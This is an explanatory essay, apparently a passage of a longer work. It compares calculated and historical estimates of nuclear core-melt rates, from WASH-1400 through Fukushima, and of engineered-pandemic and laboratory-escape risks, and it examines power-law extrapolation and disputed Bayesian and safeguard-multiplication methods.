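| Emergency cooling works | Core is safe | About 1 in 100 |
| Emergency cooling fails, but operators restore cooling in time | Core is safe | About 1 in 560,000 |
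| Emergency cooling fails and operators do not restore it | Core melts | 1 in 5 million |

The analyst uses a fault tree to find the chance that emergency cooling fails, working backwards through the possible causes. Suppose the system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and one valve that both need. It fails if the valve or both pumps fail. Each pump fails to start one time in 100, so both fail one time in 10,000 if they are independent. If the valve also fails one time in 10,000, the system fails about twice in 10,000. If there is a one in ten chance that the operators cannot restore cooling, the melt frequency is 1/100 × 2/10,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 5 million.

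Multiplying the two pumps' failure probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose 5% of pump failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flooded room or the same mistake by the same mechanic. Both pumps then fail together one time in 2,000 from shared causes alone, and the melt frequency rises to about 1 in 1.4 million. A third identical pump would hardly help. Three independent failures would happen one time in a million, but a shared cause would still disable all three pumps one time in 2,000.

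In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to a seal while using a candle to search for air leaks. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the fire burned for seven hours and damaged cables that controlled safety systems for two reactors. Neither core melted, but the fire disabled equipment that a simple fault tree would treat as separate.

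The failure rates of individual parts are the best-supported element of such a calculation. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) write in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that the rates in earlier assessments generally agreed with operating experience for components and for four of the five types of safety system that analysts compared. The list of accident paths is harder to check, because nobody can prove that it is complete. Wheatley and colleagues report that 30% of the significant near misses at American plants between 2000 and 2010 involved sequences that the plants' own assessments had left out.

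### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full assessment of this kind was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975). Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years at a cost of four million dollars. They traced thousands of accident paths and put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. For the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

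Rasmussen's team conceded that nobody could prove the list of accidents complete, but thought they were unlikely to have missed one that would significantly change the total. They also warned readers not to multiply their figure by 1,000 to get the risk from 1,000 reactors in the year 2000, because later reactors would probably be safer.

The summary was less careful. It put the chance that 100 reactors would cause an accident killing 1,000 people at one in a million a year, the same as the chance that a meteor would do so. Critics attacked the calculations so strongly that in 1977 the NRC asked Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to lead an outside review. The result was Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues' *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978). According to the NRC's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study*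 (2011), the reviewers praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible".

According to an NRC summary, the reviewers could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed the error bounds were generally far too narrow. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that Rasmussen's findings might be right and that there was no way to measure whether they were. The NRC accepted the review and, as quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, announced that it "does not regard as reliable" the study's estimate of overall risk.

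Consultants at Science Applications, Inc. compared the Lewis review with the electricity industry's own and thought the study had erred in the other direction. Their most likely estimate, in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, was that the study's average melt rate was 12 times too high. They agreed that its error bars were too narrow, by a factor of 13.

### Three Mile Island

Two months after the NRC withdrew its support for the number, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a valve that had stuck open, and the operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977 without destroying the core.

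The accident renewed support for risk assessment. Engineers had designed reactors mainly to survive the sudden break of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and operator errors could matter more. The commissions that investigated the accident called for more work of this kind.

*On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method* (Martz, 1979) gives the study's full distribution for the meltdown rate. The familiar 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year was the median, the mean was about 1 in 11,000, and the 90% range ran from 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 3,300. American reactors had run for about 310 reactor-years by then. The chance of at least one meltdown in that time was about 1.5% at the median rate and only 9% at the top of the range. One accident can't settle the rate, but it favoured the higher end of the range.

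For several years analysts disagreed about whether a core had melted. *WASH-1400* (1981) compared the reactor study of that name with records from American reactors, from reactors worldwide, and from both together with US Navy reactors, and concluded that the study's melt probability "cannot be an underestimation". Lewis (1984), in *Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability*, took the study as a prior and "no core melt yet" as the evidence, and lowered the mean by a factor of two to four. Engineers who examined the wreck at Three Mile Island during the 1980s found that about half of the core had melted.

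Counting that one accident as a melt more than doubles the estimated rate. Martz fitted a prior to the study's results that is equivalent to 0.8 imaginary melts in 10,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 12,500. Adding 310 reactor-years moves the estimate to 1 in 12,900 if they include no melt and to 1 in 5,700 if they include one. Even after the examination, some definitions would have excluded the accident. A 1987 draft NRC study described a core melt as one in which molten fuel penetrates the reactor vessel, which did not happen at Three Mile Island.

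### Counting the accidents

After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, several researchers estimated the rate of core melts from the world's accident record instead of relying on calculations. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted four core melts in 14,766 reactor-years up to the end of 2011. That is about one per 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence interval from one per 1,442 to one per 13,548.

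The four accidents were Chapelcross in Scotland (1967), Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl in the Soviet Union (1986) and Fukushima. Rose and Sweeting left out a 1957 fire at Windscale in England because that reactor made plutonium for weapons. They left out melts at Simi Valley and Monroe in the United States because those reactors were experimental, and Lucens in Switzerland because it was also experimental and its core had probably not melted down.

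Rose and Sweeting also counted Fukushima as one event, although three reactors melted down there, because a single earthquake and tsunami caused all three meltdowns. This is sensible for the confidence interval, which assumes independent events, but harder to defend for the rate itself, because they wanted the chance that a given reactor melts down in a given year. If Fukushima is one event, the matching exposure would be years of operation per site, not per reactor.

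Other researchers counted different sets of accidents. Wheatley and colleagues count five core-damage accidents at commercial plants (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima). They call it "improper and misleading" to include experimental and weapons reactors, and they treat melts of less than 1% of a core as near misses. Cochran's 2011 list, the longest that Siu and colleagues cite, has 11 events and includes prototypes and small melts in any reactor that was ever connected to the grid.

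The table below applies these choices to the same exposure. The last column is a new calculation. No power reactor has had a core melt since Fukushima, and the number of operating reactors since then has been roughly 390 to 440, depending on whether the count includes idle Japanese reactors. That brings the total to about 21,000 reactor-years by the end of 2026.

| What counts | Melts | Rate to end of 2011 | Rate to end of 2026 |
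|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima as one | 3 | 1 in 4,900 | 1 in 7,000 |
| The same plus Chapelcross (Rose and Sweeting) | 4 | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 5,250 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima as three | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 4,200 |
| The same plus Chapelcross | 6 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 3,500 |
| Prototypes and small melts too (Cochran) | 11 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 1,900 |

The choices change the rate by less than a factor of four, far less than the choice of exposure changed Harling's estimates. Narrowing the class of reactors has a larger effect. Cochran also calculated the rate for only boiling-water reactors with the two older types of containment building, a class that includes the reactors at Fukushima. He got three melts in 1,900 reactor-years, or one per 630, but a class is bound to look dangerous if it is defined after an accident to fit the reactors involved.

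Agreement between two estimates can also mislead when they count different accidents. Siu and colleagues describe an estimate by Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence that, like Rose and Sweeting's, uses four events. It counts them over 14,500 reactor-years, and so starts from almost the same rate. But its four events are Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima. It counts Fukushima as three events instead of one and omits Three Mile Island and Chapelcross, so the total happens to be the same.

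Whether the record contradicts the Reactor Safety Study also depends on these choices. With four melts by 2026, the 95% interval runs from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 19,000, which just excludes the study's figure of 1 in 20,000. With three, it runs from about 1 in 2,400 to 1 in 34,000, which includes it. The study also covered only American water-cooled reactors. Chernobyl and Chapelcross had quite different designs, with graphite cores, so neither is a fair test of the study's figure.

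Rose and Sweeting used their rate to forecast three meltdowns in 25 years for a world with 443 reactors. At that rate, the chance of no meltdowns between 2012 and 2026 was about one in six. The absence of meltdowns since Fukushima is therefore mild evidence that the rate has fallen or was never quite that high.

### Whether the industry learns from accidents

Calculating a single rate assumes that reactors have always been equally dangerous. Four meltdowns are too few to test that, so Rose and Sweeting turned to lists of smaller accidents, reasoning that operators who learn should have fewer accidents of all kinds. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps member states' reports public for only 12 months, so they had to use unofficial lists.

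One list, from *The Guardian*, had 16 relevant events. The rate stayed at about one per 1,000 reactor-years, with no significant sign of learning. The other list, by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, had 99 events because it included any accident that killed someone or did more than $50,000 of damage. Its rate fell from 10 per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to 4 in 2010. That decline is statistically significant but modest, given that the industry's experience grew more than 150-fold over the same period.

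The answer changed with the database, but the two results do not really conflict. The standard error on the learning rate from *The Guardian*'s list is about as large as the learning effect in Sovacool's, so learning at the pace Sovacool's list suggests could easily go unnoticed in 16 events.

More than half of the accidents on Sovacool's list happened in the United States, which had 13 per 1,000 reactor-years, compared with fewer than 4 elsewhere. Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American reactors were more accident-prone or American accidents were easier to find. If reporting differs that much between countries, it may also have changed over time, and more open reporting in later years would hide some of the safety gains from learning.

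### Accidents that may not fit the pattern

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) later built a larger database for *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, with 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014 involving mines, fuel factories and transport as well as reactors. They measured each accident by its cost in dollars, adding $6 million for every death. The rate of accidents costing over $20 million dropped after Chernobyl and then settled at about two or three per 1,000 plants each year.

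Accident sizes also changed after 1980. The median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the distribution developed a much heavier tail, close to a power law. Fukushima accounted for nearly 60% of the total damage in the database. This finding also depended on the data. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2018), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, used Sovacool's older list of 99 events and found no significant change in the distribution of sizes between periods.

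Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette argued that the very worst accidents do not fit even this heavy-tailed distribution. They call such events "dragon kings". In their account, once an accident passes some threshold, each failure causes others and the accident escalates out of control. If so, extrapolating from smaller accidents cannot give the frequency of the worst ones.

Their best evidence comes from 15 accidents that scored above 3.5 on a scale that rises by one for each tenfold increase in the amount of radiation released. Eleven followed the expected pattern. The other four, Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Kyshtym, formed a cluster between 7 and 8. A model that treated the largest accidents as a separate group fitted the data significantly better than one that did not (p = 0.04).

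This is weak support for a large claim, since two of the four accidents classed as giants are doubtful members of the group. Kyshtym was a 1957 waste explosion at a Soviet weapons plant, a kind of facility that the 2018 database excludes from its count of reactor accidents. Three Mile Island released mostly inert gases that do little harm. Counting only radioactive iodine, with the figures in Siu and colleagues, Chernobyl scores 7.4 on the scale and Fukushima 6.4, but Three Mile Island scores only 1. The evidence from costs was weaker still, with p-values around 0.1, and Wheatley and colleagues say there are too few giant accidents to describe their distribution.

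They nevertheless used a heavier tail for the largest accidents in their forecasts. The forecasts gave a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, and of one at least as costly as Three Mile Island within ten. No reactor accident that costly has happened in the eleven years since, but under the model the chance of this was more than 40%. They warned that the uncertainty in such forecasts was "tremendous".

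### The regulator's reply

After Fukushima, critics pointed out that the record implied a much higher accident rate than the industry had calculated. Sornette and colleagues noted that if reactors damage their cores once in 10,000 reactor-years, the high end of typical assessments, about one such event should have occurred by 2011, but three to five had. They attributed the gap to the method of calculation, which treats a plant as a single reactor in an orderly environment and so leaves out cascading failures and disasters that strike several reactors at once.

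In 2013 George Apostolakis, a risk analyst then serving as an NRC commissioner, started the project that became Siu and colleagues' report. They object to the world average mainly because it treats all reactors as exchangeable, meaning identical in design and operation and unchanged over time. Assessments of 61 American reactors, mostly done since 2008, gave core-damage rates from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000. A plant's risk depends substantially on its location and how many backup generators it has. Plants have also changed, partly because of earlier accidents and partly because of the assessments.

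This is a good reason not to apply a world average to a particular plant. But the calculations also need exchangeable components. In his 2014 talk *Beware of the Assumptions*, Apostolakis explained that a global average uses statistics about whole plants, while risk assessment uses statistics about components. Siu and colleagues think that components are approximately exchangeable, which is plausible because one pump resembles another more closely than Chernobyl resembles a plant in Ohio.

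Their second reply is that probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) have a different purpose. "PRAs do not make predictions," they write. They compare a PRA to a gambler's knowledge that seven is the most likely total of two fair dice, which does not mean the next throw will be a seven. The NRC mostly needs to compare options, such as the risk before and after a plant changes its equipment. An error that affects both figures matters less when the NRC subtracts one from the other.

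Assessments have clearly been useful in this way. They showed that losing all alternating-current power was a leading danger to a plant, and in 1988 the NRC began requiring every plant to withstand such a loss for a set time. A loss of power led to the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi. The same tsunami flooded the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant, but one outside power line survived there and the operators saved all four reactors.

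The calculated rates can still be tested, despite the dice analogy. A thousand throws could refute a false claim about dice, even though one throw could not. The reactors need not be alike, because one can add up each reactor's own calculated rate over all its years of operation and compare the total with the number of accidents. Siu and colleagues take the first step when they add the rates of all American plants to get a 1 in 200 chance of core damage somewhere in the country each year.

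The United States record is a weak test of the calculated rates. Assessments from the mid-1990s imply an average of about 1 accident in 10,000 reactor-years. Over the 3,840 reactor-years that Siu and colleagues count, that rate predicts 0.4 accidents and about a one in three chance of at least one. One occurred. The calculated rates fit the world record less well. At 1 in 10,000, the 21,000 reactor-years to 2026 should have produced about two accidents, and the chance of at least the three that occurred was about 35%. At the 1 in 20,000 typical of recent American assessments, that chance was 9%. The calculated rates look somewhat too low for the world as a whole, but the number of accidents does not show that they are wrong by a factor of ten.

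For large releases of radiation, the comparison again depends on a definition. Assessments typically put the yearly rate of a large early release at about 1 in 100,000 per reactor or less, which implies about 0.15 releases in 15,000 reactor-years. Sornette and colleagues count two to four large releases. Siu and colleagues count only Chernobyl, because the NRC calls a release "early" only if it comes before people nearby can be moved to safety, and the evacuation around Fukushima began before the main releases. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of two or more releases was 1%, so the assessments look badly wrong by Sornette's count. The chance of at least one, as in Siu's count, was 14%.

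Siu and colleagues concede that global statistics are "not entirely devoid of value", because a large gap between the two estimates should prompt analysts to re-examine their models.

### Treating the calculation as an expert's opinion

Apostolakis had worked on combining the two kinds of evidence long before joining the NRC. In *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) proposed treating the Reactor Safety Study as the opinion of an expert who might be mistaken. They began with a prior for the melt rate based on operating experience, including near misses. They then updated it with the study's estimate, taking the critics' objections into account when modeling how far to trust the study.

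In Martz's account of their figures, the prior for the melt rate per reactor-year, λ, was proportional to λ^(−0.88) × e^(−120λ), which is equivalent to 0.12 melts in 120 reactor-years. Its mean was 1 in 1,000, but it was so broad that it provided very little information. The expert's opinion contributed a factor of λ × e^(−6,667λ), equivalent to observing one melt in 6,667 reactor-years. Multiplying the two gives λ^(0.12) × e^(−6,787λ), or 1.12 melts in 6,787 reactor-years. The resulting mean is about 1 in 6,000, with a 90% range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000.

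The model of the expert's credibility in effect raised the study's estimate threefold, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 6,667, to allow for the critics.

Martz, the statistician who later estimated the risk from Shuttle boosters, objected that they should have put opinion in the prior and updated it with data, not the reverse. The order doesn't affect the result, because Bayes's theorem multiplies the two factors either way. His stronger objection was that opinion supplied 6,667 of the 6,787 reactor-years, so a judgement about how far to trust the study determined most of the answer.

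Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979), in *Reply to "On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method"*, answered that for very rare events the new evidence will nearly always be expert opinion. In a later *Reply to "Comments on the Bayesian Method"*, they said that their approach was valuable less for its numbers than for making analysts quantify how they used an expert's judgement. They conceded that they should have shown how the result varied with the assumptions.

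If Apostolakis and Mosleh had accepted the study's figure of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, their combined estimate would have been about 1 in 18,000 instead of 1 in 6,000. Over the world's 21,000 reactor-years to 2026, the lower rate would give 1.2 melts and the higher rate 3.5. The actual number is between three and six, leaving aside prototypes and small melts. Their estimate was for American reactors, which have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At their rate, about 0.8 melts would be expected there, and one has occurred, which is also compatible with the lower rate. They had only 310 reactor-years of data, without an acknowledged melt, but their estimate has held up better than the study's median, mainly because they took the study's critics seriously.

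## Engineered pandemics: estimates from different kinds of data

No confirmed pandemic has come from a deliberately altered pathogen, so analysts cannot check their estimates against past cases the way nuclear engineers could eventually check theirs against a handful of meltdowns. Analysts instead use records of other events, such as laboratory infections, terrorist attacks and wars, and have to guess how those events relate to engineered pandemics.

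Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used three kinds of evidence to estimate the yearly probability of human extinction from biological weapons. They needed the estimate to judge whether preventing such an extinction would save more life per dollar than ordinary biosecurity spending.

| Evidence | Calculation | Factors that are guesses | Yearly chance of extinction |
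|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 2% by 2100, spread over 92 years | The whole figure | 2 in 10,000 |
| Laboratory accidents | 0.002% to 0.1% × 2 × 4 × 1/10,000 | Share of research done in the US (a quarter); chance that a pandemic ends humanity (1/10,000) | 1.6 in 100 million to 8 in 10 million |
| Terrorist attacks | 1 × (5 billion)^(−0.5) × 1/10 | That the power law continues to 5 billion deaths; chance of extinction after that (1/10) | 1.4 in a million |
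| Wars | 1/2 × (5 billion)^(−0.41) × 1/10 × 1/10 | The same two, and the share of such wars in which bioweapons do the killing (1/10) | 0.5 in a million |

The highest estimate is about 14,000 times the lowest. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call all the estimates initial guesses, useful only for comparing orders of magnitude.

### The survey and the accident assessments

The 2% is the median answer from an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. It measures exactly what Millett and Snyder-Beattie wanted, but nobody had tested how well the participants estimated probabilities or corrected for who chose to answer.

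According to *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*, participants in the same survey gave a median 10% chance to an engineered pandemic killing more than a billion people by 2100. Together with their 2% median for extinction, this suggests that about one such disaster in five would kill everyone. For natural pandemics the medians were 5% and 0.05%, or one in a hundred.

The accident estimate starts from a risk assessment that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific prepared for the US government on research that makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Gryphon put the yearly chance that an accident in the United States would start a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. It considered deliberate misuse about as serious a risk as accidents, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled the figure. They then multiplied by four, assuming that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. That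 gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year.

The final step multiplies by the chance that such a pandemic leads to extinction or permanent collapse. They chose 1 in 10,000, which they called "somewhat arbitrary", though it affects the result more than all the earlier steps. About one laboratory pandemic in 36 would have to end humanity to match the survey's figure, even at the top of the accident range. At the bottom of the range, the risk would be lower than the survey's figure even if every pandemic caused extinction. So the survey participants either expected far more pandemics than the accident assessment implies, perhaps from weapons programmes it did not cover, or thought pandemics were far more likely to kill everyone.

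The accident figures were also uncertain. Two of the consultants, Ritterson and Casagrande, called in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017) for basic research into how laboratory accidents happen.

### How a power law gives a probability

The estimates from attacks and wars rely on the frequency of these events falling with size roughly as a power law, as it does for asteroids. If the smallest event has size 1, the share of events larger than x is x^(−k). Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a k of 0.5 for chemical and biological terrorism, so each tenfold increase in size cuts the share by a factor of about three (the square root of ten), whether from 1 to 10 or from 100 million to a billion.

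The share of attacks that kill at least 5 billion people is 1 in 71,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year, based on the historical rate, and a one in ten chance that an attack this deadly would lead to human extinction through social collapse or other after-effects. For wars, they used a k of 0.41, which gives a share of about 1 in 9,500, and assumed a new war every two years.

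To estimate k, an analyst first chooses a cut-off size, because small events often do not follow the power law. For each event at least that large, the analyst divides its size by the cut-off and takes the natural logarithm. The best estimate of k is one divided by the average of these logarithms. Suppose four attacks killed 10, 20, 50 and 400 people and the cut-off is 10. The logarithms are 0, 0.69, 1.61 and 3.69, their average is 1.5, and k is about 0.67. A record with more giant events has a higher average and a lower k.

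A computer can choose the cut-off by trying each possible value and keeping the one whose fitted curve is closest to the data. A cut-off that is too low includes small attacks that follow a different pattern, while one that is too high discards useful data.

### A short extrapolation

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used this method to ask whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a statistical outlier. Their database listed 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. The attack on New York killed 2,749 people, and the next largest killed about 500.

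Fitting the data without the New York attack gave an exponent k of 1.4 for attacks with at least ten deaths. The expected share of those attacks that reach 2,749 deaths is (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or 1 in 2,600. There were 994 attacks with at least ten deaths, so the expected number on that scale is 0.38, which means a 32% chance of at least one in 40 years.

Because a few large attacks strongly affect the fit, Clauset and Woodard repeated it on 10,000 random resamplings of the data. The average chance of an attack as deadly as 9/11 was 30% with a fixed cut-off and 35% when the cut-off could vary too, with a 90% range of 18% to 67% for the latter. They also tried two other curves whose tails eventually fall faster than a power law, which gave 11% and 19%. They could not distinguish these curves from the power law using the data. Under all these choices, 9/11 was not exceptionally unlikely, mostly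 because the extrapolation is short, with the New York attack less than six times as deadly as the next deadliest.

The exponent, k, changed much more than the conclusion did. For attacks before 1998, k was 0.92. In a different database, which used a broader definition of terrorism and included a massacre of 1,180 refugees in Rwanda, it was 1.91. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, had also found that k rose by about 0.5 after 1998. They thought a change in record-keeping might explain the rise, because their database had mostly left out domestic attacks until then.

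The choice of exponent makes little difference when extrapolating over a short range. The pre-1998 exponent gives a 48% chance of an attack on the scale of 9/11, compared with 35% for the whole-period exponent. But if the same exponent held from ten deaths to 5 billion, raising it from 0.92 to 1.4 would cut the share of attacks that large by a factor of 15,000.

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack on the scale of 9/11 between 2012 and 2021. With 2,000 deadly attacks a year, it was 19% to 46%, depending on the curve. With 400 a year it was 4% to 12%, and with 10,000 it was 64% to 94%. No attack in that decade killed as many people, unless one counts the Islamic State's massacres of Yazidis in 2014 as a single attack. At 2,000 attacks a year, a decade without an attack on that scale was more likely than not, so the result is weak evidence for or against the method.

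Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that the statisticians who discussed the paper mainly questioned how best to model extreme events and whether attacks can be treated as independent draws from a single unchanging distribution. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objects more generally to predicting rare events from history alone. Clauset and Woodard had agreed that the process behind attacks was unlikely to stay the same in the long term, since technology and politics change.

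### Nineteen attacks and 5 billion deaths

Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolate much further. Their k of 0.5 matches the value Clauset and colleagues fitted to only 19 chemical and biological attacks since 1968. The largest of these, the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, had a recorded size of 5,012. An event that kills 5 billion people would be about a million times larger.

For attacks this large, a small change in the exponent k has a large effect. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the share of attacks that kill more than 5 billion people roughly tenfold, from 1 in 71,000 to 1 in 660,000. Clauset and colleagues gave k a standard error of 0.2. Moving k one standard error from 0.5 puts the yearly chance of extinction at about 1 in 8,000 if k is 0.3 and about 1 in 60 million if k is 0.7. That range covers nearly the whole gap between the survey estimate and the lowest accident estimate.

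The attack sizes in that fit include injuries as well as deaths, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie applied the exponent to deaths alone. The Tokyo attack killed about a dozen people. Replacing its recorded size of 5,012 with that number and leaving the other 18 attacks unchanged would raise k to about 0.6, so the way an analyst records this one attack changes the estimated chance of extinction about tenfold.

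The rate of one attack a year does not match the exponent either. The rate comes partly from a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, many of them hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. Only the American anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone, and they killed five people. If deaths in those incidents followed the power law with k = 0.5, about 19 of the 42 should have killed at least five people.

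Clauset and Woodard, who counted only deaths, estimated a 2% chance of a chemical or biological attack on the scale of 9/11 over 40 years. One attack a year with a k of 0.5 implies a 54% chance of such an attack over the same period. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe their models as conservative, but by this comparison their estimate is probably too high for past technology.

An analyst could avoid such a small sample by using all 13,274 terrorist attacks. With Clauset and Woodard's exponent, the yearly chance of an attack that kills 5 billion people would then fall from 1 in 71,000 to about 1 in 60 billion. But nearly all of those attacks involved guns and bombs, which cannot spread from person to person. The 19 attacks are more relevant, though few of the weapons used in them could spread either. The record is also too short to establish the rate.

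The war estimate, by contrast, may be too low. The formula depends on the death toll at which the power law begins, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie set at one. The standard list of wars, kept by the Correlates of War project, includes only those with at least 1,000 battle deaths. If their 97 wars came from such a list, the share that kills more than 5 billion people would be (5 billion/1,000)^(−0.41), or 1 in 560. The yearly risk would then be about 9 in a million, 17 times their figure.

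### The dispute over laboratory escapes

Researchers who started from the same record of laboratory infections reached estimates that differed by a factor of about 30 million, even though these infections are much more common than mass-casualty attacks and might seem to offer firmer evidence.

In 2014 the US government paused new funding for some experiments that could make influenza and certain other viruses more dangerous. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and gave an example of how to calculate the risk. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories licensed to handle dangerous pathogens reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. The record covered 2,044 laboratory-years, so the rate was 0.2% per laboratory-year.

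The chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak is 5% to 60%, according to simple models and a simulation. Multiplying this by the infection rate from one set of laboratory records gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each laboratory-year of work on a virulent, transmissible flu virus. A US government institute recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1 per 100 full-time worker-years. Using that rate instead gives a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of a pandemic per worker-year.

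Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that a pandemic would kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people, assuming that it would infect 24% to 38% of 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. The 2 million figure seems to be a slip, since the low ends of their assumptions multiply to about 17 million, which fits their stated minimum of 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

They said the estimate could be too high because most such work takes place in laboratories with extra precautions. They said it could also be too low because they had counted infections only at level 3 but laboratory-years at every level, as no separate figure for level 3 laboratory-years was public.

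Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam whose group did such experiments, replied that the record did not describe a laboratory like his. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, he started from the same American reports but counted workers instead of laboratories, then lowered his estimate of the risk to account for each safeguard.

| Step | Factor | Basis |
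|---|---|---|
| Chance of infection with a virus, per worker-year | Under 1 in 70,000 | None of the four infections involved a virus |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | ÷ 10 | Assumed |
| Vaccination of staff | × 0.35 | Studies of the general population |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | × 0.2 | Studies of treated people |
| Chance that an infection spreads | × 5% to 60% | Same as Lipsitch and Inglesby |
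| Infected staff give off less virus | ÷ 100 | Assumed, with some support from studies |
| Quarantine | ÷ 100 | One contact instead of about 100 |
| Virus spreads less well in people than pandemic flu | ÷ 2 | Assumed from animal experiments |

The result is at most 3 in a trillion per worker-year. Ten people had access to the laboratory, so Fouchier expected an infection to spread to others less than once every 33 billion years.

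Fouchier's basic objection is sound. A specialised laboratory may well be much safer than the average of 292 laboratories doing different work, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that a risk assessment should take some account of this. But Fouchier admitted that nobody had an exact figure for how well individual safety measures work. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby called his first factor of 10 arbitrary and criticised the factor of 100 for quarantine in similar terms.

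They also objected to his use of zero. If nobody has seen an event in n laboratory-years, the true rate could plausibly be anything up to 3/n. For 2,044 laboratory-years that is 0.15%, slightly below the 0.2% he wanted to replace. Many of those laboratories may not have worked with viruses, which would make the record of virus infections shorter still. Many of the workers in the record also had access to vaccines and drugs, so reducing the rate again for those safeguards counts them twice.

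The most serious problem is that Fouchier multiplied the factors as though the safeguards failed independently. Reactor analysts had learned that a single flooded room can disable two pumps. Likewise, drugs and quarantine can both fail if nobody notices an infection. If one infection in 20 goes unnoticed and neither factor of 100 applies in those cases, the two factors together reduce the risk about 20-fold instead of 10,000-fold.

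It is realistic to worry that dangerous material will leave a containment laboratory by mistake. Lipsitch and Inglesby describe three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff sent out such material, believing it to be harmless or free of a dangerous contaminant. The containment laboratory's safeguards could not protect people in the laboratory that received the material.

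Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time*, multiplied a 3 in 10,000 chance that an infection would reach the community by a 10% chance that it would then spread worldwide. The result, 3 in 100,000, is far closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures than to Fouchier's. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is probably too high for the best laboratories, but it relies on counted infections and a contested rate of spread, while Fouchier's relies on several risk reductions that nobody had measured all working together.

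There have been too few laboratory infections to establish how likely one is to spread. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that none of the 11 infections at all safety levels between 2004 and 2010 passed to anyone else. With 95% confidence, that rules out only a chance of spread above about 24% per infection. It rules out even less for flu, which spreads more easily than most of the agents involved.

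Using a longer record would require deciding which disputed cases to count. Some researchers think a laboratory accident or vaccine trial caused the 1977 flu epidemic. Fouchier replied that nobody knows, and that laboratories then had much weaker containment. The origin of COVID-19 is also disputed. The number of pandemics from laboratories could therefore be zero, one or two, depending on which of these events an analyst includes.

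### Estimates for natural pandemics

Natural pandemics have a much longer record, but the choice of period matters there too. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* criticises an estimate that outbreaks from animals kill an average of 3.3 million people a year, scaled to today's population. The estimate's data start with the 1918 flu, which raises the average almost tenfold, and the next outbreak on the list came 30 years later. Leaving out 1918 would ignore the worst pandemic of the century, but including it gives great weight to a disease that struck before antibiotics.

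David Manheim argued in *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk* (2018) that the chance of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than the historical record suggests. Modern travel and crowded cities may have raised the risk, while medicine may have lowered it, so the record could overstate or understate today's risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues later calculated that our species' survival for 200,000 years puts a low upper limit on the natural risk of extinction.

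### What the historical data leave out

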